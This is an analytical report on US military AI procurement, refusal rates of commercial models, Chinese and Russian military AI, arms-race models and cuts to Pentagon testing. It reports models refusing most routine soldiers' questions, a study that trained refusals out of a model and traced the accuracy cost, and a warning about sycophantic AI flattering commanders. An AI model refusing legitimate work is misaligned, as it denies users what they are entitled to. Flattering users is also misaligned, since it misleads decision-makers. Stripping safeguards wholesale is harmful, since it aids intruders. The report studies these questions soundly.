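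Excluding Anthropic may have hurt the military more than accepting its terms would have, because units have to replace a tool they were already using in a war. Adding vendors made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company's policies or solvency, but it could have added them without blacklisting anyone. Kane and Chaudhry think it problematic to leave decisions about limits to companies. They are more worried that the Pentagon now has an incentive to favour vendors with few limits, even though it can't independently verify what any vendor delivers. A June 2026 presidential memorandum reinforced that incentive.

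### How often models refuse military requests

The most detailed measurements come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and commonly ask, choosing ones that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put them to 31 public models. These are some of the results:

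| Model | Answered | Refused outright |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% |

In the remaining cases the model avoided the question, gave a blank reply or lacked the information. Blank replies made up 12.8 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results. The researchers think these came from separate filters, which a supplier could remove fairly easily for a military customer.

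Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 11 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Yet the Pentagon banned Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. The comparison suggests that a buyer can negotiate a contract that allows "any lawful use" and still receive a model that refuses most of the difficult questions. However, it covers commercial versions, and government versions may behave quite differently. Newer models have also replaced many of those in the table, so the ranking may have changed.

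The figures don't measure how often soldiers meet a refusal in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions to provoke one. If one in 50 questions at a headquarters is like these and the model refuses half of them, staff lose one answer in 100. That could still be serious if the lost answer concerns a bomb they have just found. The study also counts a reply as an answer whether or not it is correct.

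Refusals were much rarer in a test by researchers at Virginia Tech. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is about when a unit may attack a target if it expects to kill 15 civilians. The researchers had screened the questions for violence so that wording alone would not set off a model's safety filters. The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, almost never refused and averaged 95.4 per cent correct, so their wrong answers far outnumbered their refusals.

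Johns and colleagues warn that the few refusals tended to be on questions where refusing could do the most harm, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Some models apparently reacted to words like "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1 was the most willing of the public models to answer the veterans' questions, but it refused questions in nine of the 12 categories here, so a refusal rate means little without the list of questions used to measure it.

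### What fewer refusals cost

FitzGerald and colleagues also altered one of their company's own models, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with extra military training, to make it refuse less. The extra training had not reduced refusals, as this model and the original gpt-oss-20b both answered 3 per cent of the veterans' questions. The researchers produced a series of altered versions and tested each for accuracy on military and general tasks. The last column shows how often each version refused a separate set of non-military requests, of the kind that companies train models to turn down.

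| Veterans' questions answered | Change in military accuracy | Change in general accuracy | Non-military requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3% | −0.3% | +0.1% | 95% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | 57% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% | 49% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | 10% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | 4% |

The first large reduction in refusals did little harm to the model's performance, but the last did a lot. Changes beyond that made the model worse at everything, including answering the veterans' questions. The losses were also uneven. In the version that answered 79.6 per cent, accuracy on one set of combat-medicine questions barely changed, while accuracy on a set named for the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16 per cent. When the researchers looked at questions that heavily altered versions had got wrong, they found that the reasoning was the same length but mistaken more often.

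A hypothetical example shows how far it would make sense to reduce refusals. Suppose the original model gets 80 per cent of ordinary questions right, and is just as accurate on sensitive ones when it answers them. The version that answers 69.5 per cent of sensitive questions gives more correct answers overall than the original if at least about 3 per cent of a unit's questions are sensitive. The version that answers 93.1 per cent improves on that only if about half of the unit's questions are sensitive, and few units other than specialist ones would reach that figure. The calculation also treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, although a medic who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

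These results come from one small model and one way of changing it. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that the lasting solution is to build military models without the unwanted refusals, rather than remove them afterwards. That seems plausible, but they work for a firm that would benefit from orders for such models, and their paper doesn't include a model that achieves this. The firm's other military model, a version of Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7 per cent of the veterans' questions.

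### Guardrails adapted for military use

Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, argued in September 2025 that armed forces need guardrails for their own protection. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, she accepts that some commercial guardrails, such as those that discourage users from killing people, don't suit military use. But she thinks removing them all without replacements could have severe consequences.

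She worries first about intruders. Chinese hackers have broken into American systems with stolen credentials, and could use the same technique to reach a military AI system or the company that trains it, and alter its output. She also worries about insiders. Edward Snowden needed years to learn his way around the National Security Agency's systems, but a disgruntled novice could use an AI trained on military networks to find the loopholes. She also imagines a nuclear weapons guard who has come to believe, through conversations with a chatbot, that the world is a simulation. She wants the Pentagon and AI companies to work out which requests a model should block, redirect, or report to a commander.

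The refusal data support her view that commercial guardrails need changing, since models refused many questions that veterans considered routine. They also support her warning against removing the guardrails wholesale, because as the altered model became more willing to answer the veterans, its refusal rate for the non-military requests fell from 95 per cent to 10. A version that answers nearly everything a planner asks would probably also help an intruder more readily. FitzGerald and colleagues themselves want to remove only the behaviours that interfere with a mission and keep many of the others.

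But neither study tested whether guardrails stop the people Eoyang worries about. All 221 of the veterans' questions were legitimate, so they measure only false alarms. Legitimate and malicious requests can be hard to tell apart, since a security officer and a thief might use the same words to ask how someone could get past a base's sensors. A model could check the user's role, but an intruder with stolen credentials would appear to have the right one. Restricting which files each account can reach would probably do more to prevent data leaks than teaching the model to refuse. Eoyang's worry about psychological manipulation is even harder to assess, because she offers imagined cases and no measurements.

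Reporting suspicious users to commanders is hard at scale because most flags could be false alarms. GenAI.mil's early traffic averaged roughly 430,000 prompts a day. Suppose four of those came from spies or thieves. A monitor that caught all four but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would send security staff about 4,300 false alarms a day. Staff would need to combine the flags with other evidence, such as unusual downloads, before reporting anyone to a commander.

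Claude Gov's monitor is already close to one part of what Eoyang wants. It scores prompts for risk without interrupting the user, so a false alarm doesn't delay a soldier, and it doesn't share the scores with the company that built it. However, it can't stop a leak in progress, and the scores are useful only if someone in the government reads them.

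## Do China and Russia disregard safety, and what would follow if they did?

People who want fewer limits on American military AI often assume that China and Russia accept none, and some who want to keep the limits assume much the same. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, warned against rushing AI weapons into service, yet called it "undoubtedly true" that both countries care less than the United States about ethics, safety and international law. He offered thin evidence for this, citing the high accident rate of Soviet and Russian submarines and a US commission's prediction that both countries would test their military AI less rigorously.

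Disregarding safety could mean letting a weapon act without human control, fielding one that doesn't work reliably, or accepting civilian deaths. A government can be very careful to keep control of a weapon and still do little to avoid killing civilians with it.

Different kinds of evidence also answer different questions:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
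| Official statements | What a government wants others to believe about its forces | Whether its forces behave that way |
| Professional writing | Which problems officers and engineers know about and may discuss | Whether anyone acts on them |
| Procurement requests | What a force wants to buy, and how soon | Whether the product arrived and worked |
| Fielded systems | What a force is willing to use in war | How much testing came first |

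Outsiders can read plenty of Chinese statements, articles and procurement requests, but they have hardly seen China's military AI in use, because China has not fought a war for more than four decades. Russia uses AI in combat but publishes very little about how it tests its weapons.

### What Chinese officials and specialists write

On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control and warned against giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death". According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' models and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran.

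China lost nothing by making the statement and embarrassed a rival, so the statement is weak evidence of what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), do. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call Beijing's criticism hypocritical because the PLA is developing AI for war and will almost certainly use it. That charge is only partly fair, because an army can use AI to find targets and still leave the decision to fire to a person, which is all that Jiang's main demand requires. He also objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions", but he didn't define "excessively", so nobody could show that the PLA had done this.

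Chinese journal articles are more useful because specialists write them mainly for each other. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Bresnick (2024) read 130 such articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. He focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using the technology. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the rest listed no affiliation.

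The authors' worries are similar to those of American testers. They wrote that an enemy can deceive neural networks, that commanders can't see why a system recommends an action, and that systems trained on too little data fail in unfamiliar conditions. Many feared that AI would attack friendly troops or civilians, or start or widen a war. Like American defenders of testing, they also thought untrustworthy AI would be less effective, partly because soldiers would use it badly or not at all.

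Several authors criticised China's testing. They said it lacked standards for AI weapons, that trials were expensive, and that no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Some of the PLA's data existed only on paper, and some came from exercises much milder than real combat. The authors proposed standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and wanted suppliers to test each component before anyone linked it into a larger system.

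Chinese military experts have therefore noticed the risks. But this isn't evidence that the PLA tests well, since some of them complain that it doesn't. Bresnick cautions that many of these experts had no access to secret programmes, that censorship may have removed some views, and that he can't say how much influence the experts have.

He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and his search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would tend to favour writers who worry about escalation. He counted proposals for future work as signs of present weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. His study is therefore a good guide to what Chinese specialists worry about, but a poor measure of how common each worry is. Nearly all the articles also predate ChatGPT.

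*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) found a similar mixture of hope and worry in a more official source. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, examined about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's Central Military Commission. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI. Writers warned of weapons escaping control, biased training data and unintended first strikes, but some also expected AI to eventually dominate battlefield decisions.

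Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and is betting on AI anyway, because it expects new forms of warfare to make many of today's problems irrelevant. He relays a comparison with the horse manure that once covered London's streets and seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced horses. The PLA's awareness is not very reassuring, because people who expect a problem to disappear have less reason to fix it now.

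*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) counts PLA Daily articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim used keyword searches, which measure how often writers use a phrase, not how seriously they mean it. Everything in the newspaper needs official approval, so Lim treats the articles as evidence of the PLA's public commitments, not of officers' private beliefs.

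In 2026 one newspaper published both calls for speed and warnings about faults. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that in April a commentator urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. The commentator wrote that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran had shown AI's value at every stage, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results of strikes.

Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June another writer warned that AI models which flatter their users posed a "severe threat" to military decisions. For example, if a commander already favours an attack, a model asked to assess the plan might play down the risks to match his view. The writer expected such flattery to cause miscalculations, losses and collateral damage. A military can want AI quickly and also want it to be truthful,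 as American officials say they do. But a newspaper warning doesn't show whether PLA testers check a model for flattery before a headquarters starts using it.

### Why the Communist Party wants control

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A weapon that acted without orders, or a command system that an enemy had taken over, could threaten the Party's hold on power. The Party therefore has reason to keep AI under control even if it cares little about foreign civilians.

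The same motive can make AI attractive as a substitute for officers. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remained, a career discipline inspector. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and may hope AI can make up for them. If so, the PLA Daily's insistence on human command could come partly from officers defending their own positions. Lim acknowledges that the reasons for the two men's removal are uncertain, so this account of Xi's motives is an informed guess.

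The purges may also make some of the PLA's AI less reliable. If frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, a planning tool that uses their reports will give bad advice, even if engineers have tested its code carefully. The commission's leaders know that this happens, because at the end of 2025 they issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found well over a hundred articles that discussed both AI and data integrity, but none that connected political pressure to lie with the data that military AI uses. The writers may see the connection but be unable to publish it. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, are much less exposed to this problem.

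### What the PLA is trying to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools for generating deepfakes, finding ships and submarines, and supporting decisions about targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months.

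Three to six months is fast, but these contracts seem to be mostly for prototypes. The PLA might then test a prototype for years, or give it to troops the following week. The requests included no major weapons systems, and Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents. Their study is good evidence that the PLA wants to experiment quickly, but it contains very little about how the PLA decides whether an experiment has succeeded.

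According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Inexperienced officers may benefit most from a machine's advice, but they are also least likely to notice when it is wrong, so automation bias could be worse in the PLA than in a force with more experienced commanders.

### Russia's doctrine and its drones

Russia's written policy also favours human control. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, reported that the defence ministry's guiding approach was to keep a human in the loop. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a Russian doctrine in which AI interprets sensor data and makes forecasts while commanders keep formal authority and responsibility. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Russia stated that its forces strictly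 follow humanitarian law, and cited a 2022 policy document on weapons with AI.

Russia told the OSCE, a European security organisation, that it opposed making "responsible use" the only basis for future rules on military AI. The weapons Russia has used in Ukraine are much better evidence of whether it disregards safety than this objection, which doesn't show that its weapons are unsafe.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous attack drone, the V2U, with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, which could have connected them to an operator. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them or called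 off an attack. An onboard computer searches for targets using image-recognition software.

A drone like this is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping a human in the loop, unless Russian officials consider a human decision to launch it sufficient. It would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive.

CSIS also reports that Russia kept using and developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision the drones made as a group. But V2Us intercepted a month or two later still had modems, so an operator may have had some control over the seven. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of full autonomy than the later drones without modems. It is better evidence that Russia tolerates civilian harm, because Russia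 kept using and developing the drone whether software or a person had chosen those targets.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia used V2U drones to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 and that it had overtaken Ukraine in AI-powered drones, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He has an obvious interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, and perhaps in winning more money for Ukraine's own drones, but the trend he describes matches other reports. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes another new Russian drone, the Geran-4, as able to detect and strike targets on its own.

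The AI that Russia uses on a large scale is simpler. The operator of a Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, locks on to a target, and the onboard camera then follows it even if jamming cuts the link. The software tracks contrast and movement, and can't tell a tank from a tractor. Early versions of the drone reportedly cost about $300. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of the later Molniya-2 and roughly 400 Lancets, attack drones that cost around $50,000 each.

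The Pentagon's directive would class the Molniya as semi-autonomous, so an American version would need testing but not the senior review. Testers might check whether it switches to a different vehicle when its target drives behind a building. The Molniya's success is therefore a good argument for cheap production and quick testing, but not for dropping the limits on autonomous weapons.

Russian manufacturers also exaggerate how autonomous their products are. Since 2021, Kronshtadt, which makes large drones, has promoted swarms controlled by a single operator, but CSIS found no evidence that any had reached combat. Outsiders who rely on such advertising could easily overestimate how far Russia has gone in fielding autonomous weapons.

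### How Russia tests its drones

Little is publicly known about how Russia tests its drones before combat. CSIS describes a system in which civilian engineers and volunteers try out designs with front-line units, and the state then pays to mass-produce the ones that work. In 2025 the armed forces began systematically collecting drone video, data from operators and strike results, partly to train AI.

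This is a form of operational testing. It should be good at finding drones that miss or are easy to jam, but it could be poor at finding drones that hit the wrong people unless someone records those strikes as failures. A developer who sees only that a drone reached a vehicle and exploded might count a strike on a civilian car as a success.

Some evidence suggests that Russian forces reject AI that doesn't work. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the Lancet-3's autonomous lock-on had glitches. In 2024 and early 2025, Russia and Ukraine had trouble with machine-learning drones and turned to fibre-optic ones. Russian commanders want a drone to hit its target as much as anyone does, so they have a reason to care about reliability even if they accept civilian deaths.

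Formal rules are less informative. Russia spent two decades writing detailed standards for automated command systems, but the tactical system it put into production by 2018 reportedly suffered from unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Russia's draft strategy for unmanned aviation would introduce certification for drones and AI-enabled autonomous systems. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 exempts defence and security altogether, but the European Union's AI Act does too, so the exemption is weak evidence that Russia is unusually careless.

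### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how one rival giving up safety for speed could push everyone else to do the same. The model was designed for a race to build the first very powerful AI, not a race to build weapons.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so precautions always make a team less likely to win. Capability usually decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions when *μ* is small.

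The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when:

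*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

This holds if *μ* is less than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

For two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the equilibrium is *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster and a 25 per cent chance of success for each team. If both chose complete safety, each would succeed half the time and there would be no disasters. But neither team can risk choosing it alone, because its rival would then gain by cutting corners.

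What the teams know also matters. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

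Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does.

### Why the model fits many weapons badly

In this model, precautions never help a team win, but in practice they often make a weapon more effective. A faulty weapon often harms its owner before it harms anyone else, as American submariners found with the Mark 14 torpedo.

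Suppose precautions in the model also improve combat performance, by enough to make up for half of the speed lost to them. The score becomes *c* − *s*/2, so a team gains only half as much by cutting precautions, and the equilibrium safety level doubles to 2*μ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. The two bitter rivals in the earlier example now choose complete safety. If precautions improve performance by more than they reduce speed, a team has no reason to cut them, even against a reckless rival.

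In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for everyone. In war, Ukraine benefits when a Russian drone crashes on launch, and Ukraine would be foolish to respond by building worse drones. Military competition also rarely ends when one side gets a weapon first. The United States fielded LUCAS years after Iran had the drone it was copied from, yet could still use it against Iran.

The model fits better when a precaution protects people other than the army taking it. Checking whether a building is a school doesn't make a missile more accurate, and an army that skips the check may suffer little direct harm. A rival that ignores civilian harm could act somewhat faster without making its weapons less reliable. The model also fits accidental war, which would be a disaster for both sides.

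### How fear of a race can lead to skipped tests

Scharre's argument concerns what people believe about their rivals. He doesn't think military AI is an arms race in the usual sense, which requires military spending to grow unusually fast. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. His warning about testing doesn't depend on that figure, which is old.

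He prefers to speak of a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and provoke a response. If American officials believe that China is skipping tests, they may skip their own to keep up. Chinese officials may see this and do the same, even if the original belief was false.

The United States and China face some of the conditions that could lead each to cut tests because of the other. Hegseth tells his officials that they are in a race, while most of the Chinese experts Bresnick read thought the United States was ahead. The PLA Daily commentator cited America's campaign in Iran as a reason for China to speed up. None of this proves that either country has cut a particular test for this reason.

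Scharre's main example doesn't prove it either. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, killed 30 American service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift during descent. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

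The V-22 is strong evidence that schedule pressure can lead to skipped tests and deaths, but that pressure came from a budget, not a foreign rival. It seems plausible that fear of China would have a similar effect, though military leaders also have a strong interest in weapons that work and obey orders. Skipping tests killed the aircraft's own users, which is another reason to doubt that it helps a force compete.

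A country with a slow bureaucracy can field a weapon late and still not have tested it properly. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet the programme took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment.

Scharre recommends that governments invest visibly in testing, share some information about their test procedures, and avoid talking about an AI arms race. This advice is compatible with the race model's finding that the race is safest when rivals don't know each other's capabilities. The United States could show that it tests its weapons carefully without revealing how good they are, although a determined rival might see careful testing as a chance to get ahead.

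### If a rival does cut corners

How a country should respond depends on who is harmed by the rival's haste. If the rival gains a useful weapon, the country has a case for accepting more risk. In the earlier invented example, six months of testing and repair raised a system's success rate from 50 to 80 per cent. Fielding it early was better if failures did no harm and the need would last less than 16 months. If the rival's new weapon made each success during those first six months twice as valuable, fielding early would be better for any need shorter than 26 months.

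This reasoning doesn't hold for weapons whose failures do serious harm. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, fielding the weapon early gains nothing in this example. Doubling the stakes doesn't change that, no matter how urgent the threat is.

The source of the rival's advantage also matters. CSIS attributes much of Russia's progress to cheap components, simple designs, fast revision and private drone schools that train operators quickly. The United States could copy all of these without giving up human control over targets. The V2U is a harder case because it is so difficult to jam due to having no link to its operator. To match it, the Pentagon would need a weapon that nobody can recall. Its directive restricts such weapons but does not ban them.

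If neglecting safety mostly harms the country that does it, copying that country would be a mistake. A PLA headquarters that plans an attack using inflated readiness reports may send units that can't fight. Its enemy gains nothing by trusting equally bad software, and would do better to keep testing its own systems while looking for ways to deceive the PLA's.

But a reckless rival may not defeat itself. Outsiders may not learn that its weapons are faulty until a war begins, and Russia has shown that a force can recover from failed systems by revising them in combat. Faulty weapons may also harm people who have no power to fix them. When a V2U attacks the wrong vehicle in a Ukrainian city, Russia loses a cheap drone and Ukrainian civilians may die, so Russian commanders have much less reason to fix the software than if it had hit their own troops.

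Accidental escalation threatens both sides. According to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), Chinese analysts worry that AI will shorten the time leaders have to decide and mislead them with assessments based on poor data. In a crisis, neither side could easily predict what the other's "black box" systems would do, and a mistake could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

A careful country reduces this danger even if its rival is hasty. Suppose, for illustration, that each country's AI has a 1 per cent chance a year of starting a war by mistake if the country is careful, and a 3 per cent chance if it is hasty. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 2 per cent when both countries are careful, 4 per cent when one is hasty, and 5.9 per cent when both are. A country with a hasty rival therefore cuts the total by about a third by staying careful. Matching the rival's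 haste would make sense only if the extra speed reduced the danger from deliberate attacks by at least as much as it raised the danger of accidental war.

The risks are probably not independent in practice, because one side's machines may react to the other's. Scharre compares this to automated trading, where programs reacting within milliseconds have contributed to sudden market crashes. Financial regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator has that power over rival armies. Bresnick suggests the United States and China discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, standards for testing military AI, and other ways to reduce mistrust. Their first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, exposed tensions. Any agreement on testing would also be hard to verify without inspecting secret software.

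## How have doctrine and procurement followed each view?

A defence ministry that fears a hasty rival tends to set deadlines for delivering weapons and shrink the offices that can delay them. One that fears its own faults more will fund testers and require evidence before troops use a system. In the United States, the Pentagon has mostly taken the first approach since 2025, while Congress has mostly ordered the second. The Pentagon has made more progress because a defence secretary can cut an office with a two-page memorandum, whereas Congress depends on the Pentagon to set up the bodies it asks for.

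### The cut to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth told DOT&E, which oversees operational testing, to drop every function the law did not require. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), left the office with 30 civilian posts, 15 military posts and at most one senior executive. Its contractors had to leave within seven days. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is about three-quarters of the $388.8 million the office had spent so far that fiscal year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

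Published figures for the staff cut range from about half to 80 per cent because they count different people:

| Who counts as staff | Before | After | Cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians and military personnel | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Civilians only | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilians, military personnel and contractors | 194 to 294 | 46 | 76% to 84% |

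The first two rows use the figures in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The next two use GAO's figures, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The last row adds the 100 to 200 contractors that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The often-quoted figure of 74 per cent, which appears in a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026), falls between the two rows based on GAO's counts. It is unclear why one source found 82 civilians and another 106. Hegseth also sent back civilians whom the military services employed at the office, and perhaps only one of the counts included them.

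The cut is less drastic than it sounds, because the services run the tests and write the first evaluations. A former senior official told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the cut was therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe, and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E added value but was also "burdensome", and that scaling it back "might make some sense" because its scope had grown over the years.

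William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, replied in the same article that the Air Force's own testers may lack the clout to get a fault fixed. DOT&E has that clout partly because Congress and the press read its annual report. Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, said the cuts would keep it from meeting its obligations to Congress, according to CBS News.

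LaPlante's argument has since become stronger. According to Senator Warren's office, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from DOT&E's website by 31 July 2026. The services can still find faults, but it is harder for outsiders to learn about them and press for repairs.

In June 2026 GAO reported on the cut's effects on the office. DOT&E staff told its auditors that they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that often defeats drones. Ending a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the reorganisation eliminated the directorate responsible for emerging technologies.

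DOT&E had regained some civilian posts by January 2026, bringing the total to 45, according to GAO. Most of the new posts went to space and cyber. The land warfare team had five posts, down from 19 before the cut.

The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or been cancelled or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, DOT&E now has almost four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two.

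GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with one. It says the cut streamlined some processes, but there is no public evidence that weapons have been delivered sooner as a result. Congress asked the Pentagon to report on the cut's effects within 60 days of the passage of the 2026 spending law, but the Pentagon had not done so by May.

### Waivers and the 30-day rule

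The Department of War's January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In principle, the board could exempt a programme from the testing manual's rule that developers must not see the test images, because the Pentagon wrote that rule itself.

The board answers to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, currently Emil Michael. He also oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and receives monthly progress reports on the Pentagon's main AI projects. One official can therefore settle disputes quickly, but the same official can waive tests and is under pressure to show progress on the projects. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed were long overdue for removal. They do not describe particular waivers, so it is hard to judge whether the board has mostly removed duplicate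 paperwork or useful checks.

Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries so that troops can use the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. This will be a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that cannot meet the deadline may lose the contract even if its model is better. The rule is meant to keep troops from falling behind the public. If a company releases a new model every three months and approval takes six, troops will always be two releases behind. But the rule leaves testers less than a month, and they do not yet have agreed methods for testing general-purpose models.

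The strategy also changes how the Pentagon judges its projects and exercises. Officials must measure how fast projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and these measures will largely decide future funding. Failure rates are not a required measure, though "mission impact" could include them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A commander might therefore include an AI tool in an exercise to protect its budget, which would raise the usage figures without showing that the tool helped.

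Seven "pace-setting projects" were supposed to prove that this approach works. Each had six months, until 9 July 2026, to give users a first demonstration. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed the deadline and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status. Their assessment may be too harsh on two of the projects. GenAI.mil already had more than a million users, and the Pentagon had announced the launch of Agent Network in June, although a launch is not the same as a demonstration to users.

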